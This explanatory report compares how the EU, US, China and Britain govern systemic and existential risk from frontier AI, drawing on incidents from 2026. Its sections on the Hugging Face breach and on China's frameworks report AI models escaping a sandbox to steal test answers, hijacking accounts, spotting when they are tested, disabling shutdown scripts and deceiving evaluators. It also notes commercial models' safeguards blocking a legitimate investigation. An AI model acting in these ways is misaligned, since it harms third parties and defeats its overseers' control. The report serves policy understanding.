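# How governments and institutions differ in their approaches to systemic and existential risk from AI

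## The technology, the institutions and the incidents behind the debate

Governments, international bodies and AI companies disagree about how dangerous the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are and how to respond. There are only a few such systems, made by a small number of companies. The debate covers both systemic risk, a danger that spreads through connected systems or a whole society, and existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The European Union has put binding duties on developers, the United States relies largely on voluntary agreements, and China supervises its developers directly. Britain tests models with their developers' consent, and many other countries are waiting to see what the large powers do.

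### How developers make, test and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products.

Such a model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes several overlapping stages of development. The developer collects and cleans a huge body of text, images and other data, then feeds it through a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. When the network gets something wrong, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. A finished model is essentially a very large file of these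 weights. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few organisations do it.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Lawmakers find the measure convenient because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and it is probably becoming less reliable. Since early 2025, more of the improvement in models has come from refinement after pre-training and from letting models compute for longer on each answer, and the computing done to produce answers doesn't count toward the training total.

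Post-training refines the raw model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check, such as working code. They then build the model into a product. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Such products often include filters that block harmful requests and answers. These filters are separate from the model's weights, and the developer can switch them off.

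An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Developers make one by connecting a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and the controls of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans, acts, checks the result and plans again.

In pre-deployment testing, developers and sometimes outside bodies check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, such as whether it can break into computers or help a novice towards a biological weapon. Bengio's team found that results in these tests do not reliably predict what happens in real use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at finding loopholes in the tests. To find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, testers may turn off its safeguards, which means running the model in its most dangerous form before anyone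 knows how dangerous that is.

Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Researchers and less wealthy organisations benefit a good deal from this, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily. Companies also run some models only internally, and outsiders know least about these.

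### Who builds frontier models and who tries to govern them

The leading developers are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also competing. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many test scores into one index, finds that US developers built every frontier model since 2023. It estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The findings differ partly because one gap is measured in months and the other in scores, and a small difference in score can still take months to make up. They also conflict over which country has led. Stanford finds that the two countries have traded the lead since early 2025,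 while Epoch AI finds that the United States has been ahead throughout. On either account, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can probably match an American advance within about a year.

Abilities may become available to everyone even sooner. In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

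The bodies that try to govern these companies differ considerably in what they can do. Legislatures can impose duties, as the EU did in 2024 with its AI Act. The US Congress has dozens of AI safety bills before it but has passed none, so existing US AI safety laws come from individual states. Regulators enforce the rules. In Europe, the main regulator for frontier models is the European Commission's AI Office, which gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers. Its unit for this work had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Chinese regulators have concentrated on what chatbots may tell their users.

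Testing institutes have expertise but little power to compel companies to act. The two most important, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depend on companies' cooperation. Militaries buy AI and write their own rules on how much a weapon may do without human involvement. The United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and a series of international summits can commission evidence and host talks but cannot give companies orders. Much of the work therefore falls to the companies. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated a safety framework, a document stating which model abilities trigger which safeguards.

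The current official effort to address the largest dangers from AI dates from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio and colleagues record that the governments there commissioned the series of scientific reports he chairs, and that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU have nominated advisers to the latest one. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Attention then shifted towards competition. Early in 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that Europe could end up with the best rules in the world and nothing to regulate, and the EU has since delayed some of the Act's most consequential parts, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in September 2026. Events in 2026 drew attention back to safety. Anthropic withheld a model in April, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. In September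 there were public warnings of human extinction, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

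Anthropic expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to reach the same ability soon, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. It therefore gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

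At first, outsiders had to take part of this on trust. They could check the handful of flaws that Anthropic described in detail, which the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others, Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints, which would let anyone confirm later that it had known the details in April.

The episode became political because Anthropic itself had decided to restrict the model. No American law required it to, though it did discuss the model's abilities with US officials. A rival with the same model could have released it. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restriction a departure from how companies had previously released such models. In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models, but it had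 not come to a vote five months later.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a combination of its own models.

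OpenAI had been measuring how well these models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and a research prototype it never intended to release. Staff had reduced the safeguards that normally stop the models from attacking computers and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models escaped and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. In August the company attributed the incident mainly to the research model, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

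The direct damage was modest. The models reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. The only customer content the models opened was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests. Hugging Face's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions that took place between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

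People were more alarmed by how long the activity went on without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company's employees did not know about it for several days. OpenAI's security team found the anomalous activity independently, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun to contain it by the time the two companies spoke. There had also been earlier signs. A Reuters report in September, published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, described evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

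When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The case suggests that open-weight models can help defenders, but Perrigo found safety advocates worried that such models might match the attackers' abilities within months and that nobody would be able to withdraw them.

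Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists later disclosures that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also hacked outside organisations during security tests. It also reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics portal in June, and that Australia's prime minister disclosed this in September.

Some critics see the July incident as plain negligence. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. Others see an early case of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The evidence partly supports both views. Better containment and monitoring might well have prevented the breach, and OpenAI's own evidence suggests that the models were fixated on passing a test, with no sign of any wider aim. But the models also acted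 against live systems for days in ways that nobody had asked for. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it, so the July incident does not qualify, because people did stop the models. Their assessment of AI's capabilities, based on evidence from before December 2025, now seems out of date, since it listed projects lasting several days among the things that AI could not carry out independently.

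Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. A coalition of 15 US states demanded an explanation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta describing the breach as one of 80 known incidents. These were occasions when OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents during testing, and most may not have been successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI company has identified. No court has yet tested the claims.

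The incident is a useful test case for the main legal regimes because it involved circumstances that many rules cover poorly. It happened during internal testing, and one of the models was never going to be released. No person intended an attack, and the harm fell on a third party. A law that takes effect when a company releases a model may not cover any of this. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, which left the breach in what the New York Times called a murky area for enforcement. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act did require OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones. California's suit relies on older, more general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. Any country's rules can be assessed by asking whether they applied in July, whether they required OpenAI to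 tell anyone, and whether they allowed an official to order it to stop.

### The questions on which governments divide

Governments drew different conclusions from the same two events. They differ on what the danger is. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, according to a September 2026 legal overview on Mondaq, while Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, holds that Europe will never unlock AI's potential without addressing its risks. This reflects a disagreement about whether AI is for national power, economic growth or something else, and so about how much to give up for safety. Governments also disagree about whether developers should have a legal duty to act, developers should act by choice, or the state should act itself. Those that agree on a legal duty can still disagree about who checks, since a company's own tests cost the public little and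 an outside examiner needs access, staff and skill. Since September, governments have also had to say whether they want development to slow down. Even one that takes the risk very seriously may refuse to slow down if it expects its rivals to carry on.

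## What counts as systemic risk, and which models it is attached to

Part of the disagreement about danger comes from different uses of the term "systemic risk". Central bankers, researchers who study AI's social effects and EU officials each mean something different by it. Only the EU's meaning has legal force for AI developers. Under EU law, the developer of a model "with systemic risk" has extra duties.

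### The financial and social meanings

The oldest meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the world's financial regulators, agreed on a definition for the G20 governments. They called it a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. The damage spreads mainly through links between institutions. A failing bank cannot repay its lenders, which may then fail too, and a bank that sells assets quickly pushes down the value of the same assets held by other banks. So the three bodies proposed judging an institution's importance by its connections and how easily others could replace it, as well as by its size.

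In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies this idea to AI by separating linear from non-linear paths to harm. On a linear path, one step leads to the next. Non-linear paths, which Chin calls "systemic or structural", involve feedback and cascades. In Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which Chin draws on, small faults in a complex, tightly connected system can combine into a disaster even though every part seems to work as intended.

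Other researchers worry about many small harms that add up to a breakdown. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes accumulative risk from decisive risk, which is a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover by an extremely capable AI. In the accumulative case, disinformation might weaken trust in institutions while cyberattacks damage services and economic shocks use up reserves. Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

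*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over governments and companies without a single decisive event. These institutions serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI takes over enough of those roles, the institutions will need people less, and people will have less influence over them. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen, and each replacement may make sense to whoever chooses it.

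Both accounts rest more on argument than on measurement. Nobody has shown at what point separate harms begin to compound, and societies repair damage and adapt, so a long list of harms doesn't establish that a society is sliding towards collapse. But a regulator who examines incidents one at a time would probably miss such a slide.

### The EU's definition, clause by clause

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act is instead used to identify models. It builds on the general definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, where risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an unlikely disaster can count. To be systemic, a risk must also meet several conditions.

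Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Sayssa (2025), in *Systemic risk*, quotes the Act's test for these capabilities, which is that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition therefore excludes a danger, however serious, if a less capable model poses it equally. On a strict reading, a danger could also stop meeting the definition as the most advanced models improve, even though older models can still do the same damage.

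The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the harm need only be reasonably foreseeable, a regulator can act before an accident, and "society as a whole" is broad enough to include almost any large harm.

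Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on it, to their customers. This clause comes closest to the financial meaning of systemic risk, in which harm spreads from one institution to another. But a flaw in one model that passes into a thousand products also meets the condition, even if the companies that make them have no dealings with each other.

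The European Commission's *Recital 110*, a non-binding passage that guides interpretation, gives examples of systemic risk that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes. According to the recital, risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life. It also mentions a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity, an idea similar to systemic risk in finance. The EU's code of practice for developers is narrower, and Chin lists the four systemic risks it singles out: offensive hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

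### China's division by origin

Chinese officials classify AI risks by where they come from. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework has three categories of risk. Inherent risks are defects in the technology, such as invented answers, poisoned training data or faulty chips. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when AI agents and robots go wrong in use. Derivative risks are AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, up to the possibility that AI escapes human control.

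None of these categories corresponds to the EU's systemic risk. They cover risks of any scale, from badly labelled training data to the loss of human control. The framework grades severity separately, based on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and how widely people use it.

Loss of control appears in all three categories. The inherent risks include models that take permissions nobody gave them, deceive their evaluators or refuse to shut down. The application risks include agents that launch cyberattacks in the course of a legitimate task. Escape from human control altogether is a derivative risk. One passage describes a model that broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score, which closely matches what OpenAI's models did in July, though TC260 names no company. The scheme is useful for tracing one danger from a technical fault to its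 social result, but because the categories overlap, a danger's category is a poor guide to how serious it is.

The vocabulary has spread beyond technical standards. When China's Commerce Ministry proposed new export rules in October, it cited worldwide concern about AI's "inherent and derivative risks", according to the technology site IT之家 (*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

### Four cases

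The definitions come apart when applied to particular dangers.

| Case | Financial meaning | Accumulative meaning | EU legal definition | China's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many banks rely on one model | Yes | Only as one strain among many | Doubtful | Inherent (the flaw) and application (its use in banking) |
| Mass job loss | Only if unpaid debts bring down lenders | Yes | Doubtful | Derivative |
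| An AI-run cyberattack | Only if it stops a shared service, such as payments | Only if attacks keep coming | Yes, if the effects could be large | Application, often with an inherent cause |
| One model helps someone make a weapon | No | No | Yes | Application |

For a financial regulator, hundreds of banks using the same model to price loans or trade is a textbook systemic risk, because a single error would make them all wrong in the same direction at once. In a 2024 report on AI in finance, the FSB named reliance on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among its main concerns. Whether this counts as systemic risk under the AI Act is much less clear. The danger comes from everyone using the same model and would exist even if that model were small and old, so it is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities. However, the recital's mention of critical sectors and chain reactions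 supports the opposite reading. A lawyer could argue either side for a frontier model, but a specialised credit-scoring program would fall outside the definition altogether.

Mass job loss creates a similar difficulty. Chin uses it to illustrate a second-order effect, in which automation causes unemployment, which then causes political instability. This would plainly harm society as a whole, but it would result from thousands of employers adopting dozens of models, and no single developer could assess or reduce it by changing one of them. Mass job loss is also not among the code's four named risks.

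A cyberattack fits the EU's definition much better, since hacking is a capability in which frontier models stand out. The July breach is still an awkward example because it did little damage, so anyone calling it systemic has to point to what the same capability could do elsewhere. The definition allows this because it concerns what could foreseeably happen.

The weapon case is the oddest. Chin classes such weapons as a linear risk, in which one malicious person uses one capable model to cause harm directly, without a network failing or harms accumulating. In ordinary English, this is a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of mass death from which humanity could recover. It is not especially systemic, yet it is among the clearest examples of systemic risk in EU law. The EU's term therefore works best for dangers that the older meanings leave out, and least well for the two cases that economists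 and sociologists would readily call systemic.

### From a definition to a list of models

A developer cannot tell from any of these definitions whether the law covers a particular model. Lawmakers need a clear test, and most have chosen training compute.

The EU AI Act attaches systemic risk to models because nobody knows in advance what people will build with them. By contrast, it classes systems as "high-risk" when they have a sensitive use, such as credit scoring or education. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into many aircraft, civilian or military.

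Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The EU AI Act presumes that it does when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though a developer may try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size and number of users. Developers of models classified this way must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The July 2026 text of the Act, which includes that year's amendments, keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

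Other governments have settled on a figure ten times higher.

| Rule | Compute test | Other conditions or tests | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Demonstrated capabilities or a Commission decision can bring in a model below the line | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
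| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | The system must also be technically advanced and pose serious risks to people | In force since January 2026 |
| China, draft export catalogue | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking, is enough without the compute | Draft; comments closed on 15 November |

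The 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. However, the laws that share the figure address different dangers. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it does not cover slow social erosion.

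China's draft has a different purpose. It would require a licence to send a model's core technology abroad, but meeting its tests would bring no safety duty. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the three tests, and JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, confirms that meeting any one is enough. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents the size and ranking tests as applying only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for sensitive information. Both law firms treat such data as a separate ground for control, which is probably the better reading. JT&N notes that a model covered by the draft's exemptions for important data can still need a licence on the other grounds.

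The size test matters because Chinese developers have built models with trillions of parameters using less compute than the American and South Korean tests require. As of October, no released Chinese model had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the highest total was about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The EU's presumption does cover a model trained with that much compute. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

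### Working out a model's compute

A model's parameters are, roughly speaking, its weights. Its training data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

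Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula estimates that this took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure that *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article, reports from Austria's telecoms regulator.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every compute threshold in the table. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU presumes that this smaller model has high-impact capabilities, but it is below all the other compute thresholds.

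A model can have 2.4 trillion parameters but only 50 billion active ones if it uses a mixture of experts, a design that divides the network into many sections and sends each token through only a few of them. Developers who are short of chips like this design because it gives them a very large model for much less computing. Training such a model on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the least compute of the three models, although the model is the largest. It falls below every compute threshold, including the EU's, and China's limit of 2 trillion parameters is the only numerical test that covers it.

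The model's estimated training compute is only 10% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and training it on about 33.3 trillion tokens would close the gap. One of the four large Chinese models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 95 billion active parameters, judging by its name, and would reach 1.7 × 10²⁵ if trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula as used here covers only pre-training, whereas the EU counts all training computation, so a long period of refinement after pre-training could push a borderline model over the threshold.

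### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute is attractive mainly because developers have to book chips before training starts, so regulators can ask for precautions in advance. Test results come later, depend on who runs the tests, and can mislead when a model detects that it is being tested. Because 10²⁵ FLOP is very expensive, a compute threshold also spares universities and small companies without a written exemption. Within one generation of models, more compute has generally meant greater abilities, including dangerous ones.

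But the link between compute and ability changes over time. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* calls it a structural weakness that an efficient model below the threshold can have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. The threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses when answering. As a result, the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

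The same threshold also covers a growing number of unremarkable models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's line in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act lets the Commission change the number, but no single number solves the problem, because raising it would exempt more of the efficient, dangerous models along with the unremarkable ones. The threshold also drifts further from the legal definition over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, which keep improving, while the threshold has not changed since 2023.

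Compute is also a poor guide to a model's reach. It picks out models that might help with a weapon or a cyberattack, but it has little to do with how many banks rely on a model or how many jobs it replaces. China's ranking test does somewhat better because one of the possible rankings is by worldwide usage. It also adjusts automatically as the frontier advances. But it is unclear how the test would apply. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body, that existing ones often disagree, and that a top-ten place on a single narrow measure could be enough to qualify. The size test is clearer, but developers choose how many parameters a model has and could stop just short of 2 trillion.

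Compute is most defensible as a quick first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU's rules come closest to using it that way, because they combine the presumption of systemic risk with a power to designate models below the compute threshold. The model with 2.4 trillion parameters could still fall under the Act, but someone would have to test it and make the case for designating it, and the AI Office's unit for frontier models is small.

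## What counts as existential risk, and which governments plan for it

The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", which could mean anything from a national power cut to human extinction. Philosophers coined the term "existential risk" for disasters such as extinction because they thought these differed from all others. Governments disagree about whether that difference calls for action now.

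### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Ord counts three ways this could happen: everyone could die, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or humanity could become permanently stuck in a terrible form of society, though billions of people might still be alive.

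A catastrophic risk is one from which humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would be worse than anything in recorded history, but the survivors could probably rebuild. Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why the distinction might matter so much. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger than the step from peace to 99%, though most people would think the opposite, because extinction also prevents all later generations from living. Not everyone gives future people that much weight, but extinction would also kill the roughly eight billion people alive today, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend entirely on Parfit's view.

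Loss of control is a condition, distinct from its consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system strays so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, uses three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

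Loss of control over AI and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. An AI agent might escape and run on stolen computers for a year but do little damage. A cult could in principle kill everyone with a virus designed by a model that remained obedient. Loss of control would lead to extinction only if the system stayed out of human reach, gained the means to kill on an enormous scale or to take over what people need to live, and then used those means. People might also survive but never regain a say in their future, which Bostrom and Ord would both call existential. An official who promises to keep AI under human control could have any of these outcomes in mind.

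Translation makes Chinese statements harder to interpret. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. The everyday word, *shikong*, can mean either that a machine has stopped working as intended or that people have lost control of it.

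### China's wording from 2024 to 2026

China's standards committee TC260 has published a safety framework every September since 2024, changing the passages on control each time. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by CNA, traces the first two versions. In 2024 the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and therefore compete with people for control.

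In 2025 TC260 added a trigger to this scenario, a sudden leap in intelligence beyond what anyone expected. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes two Chinese scholars who connected the change to extinction. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology interpreted the principle as guarding against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework protects. Wang's commentary appeared on the website of China's internet regulator, which gives it some official standing.

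In the 2026 version, TC260 itself calls for prompt measures against risks to human survival and development, alongside risks to national security and the public interest. It also proposes work on internationally agreed guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The preface says AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and it calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction could exceed human foresight and control. Much of the evidence, once speculative, now consists of reported events, such as models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. But the sentence that mentions catastrophic risks also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

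President Xi Jinping used similar language in Shanghai in July 2026, when he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' version of the Reuters report (2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) records that he repeated the point in Washington in September, though neither government agreed to slow anything down. Xi did not mention extinction in either remark.

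Other evidence also suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously without treating it as urgent. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged in May 2026 that Beijing had raised AI safety for discussion but had not made up its mind. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

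The framework is also guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The law professor Wen Yuheng called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, in a state television interview on 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe a model during training. China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public.

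### Loss of control in European and British texts

European leaders spoke early of extinction risk from AI, but the EU's rules are more restrained. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted to the European Parliament a statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The EU's Code of Practice lists possible sources of loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but has no separate category for extinction.

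Companies that sign the code must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the measures listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risk either way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control among the risks the company assesses to meet European and Californian rules. California's SB 53 counts a model evading its developer's control as one way catastrophic risk can arise, but the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is far below extinction.

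In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He added that people didn't need to lose sleep over it yet. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park the following week refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States signed it, but it creates no legal duty.

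The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by scientists whom those governments commissioned, went further, noting that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The February 2026 edition concluded that AI did not yet have all the abilities needed for a complete loss of control, according to *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

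### Two researchers warn of extinction, and Trump calls it a hoax

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and wrote that the people developing it sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

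Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, agreed publicly while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and described this as a personal view. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human intentions. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about what AI might become if it took over the work of improving itself, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

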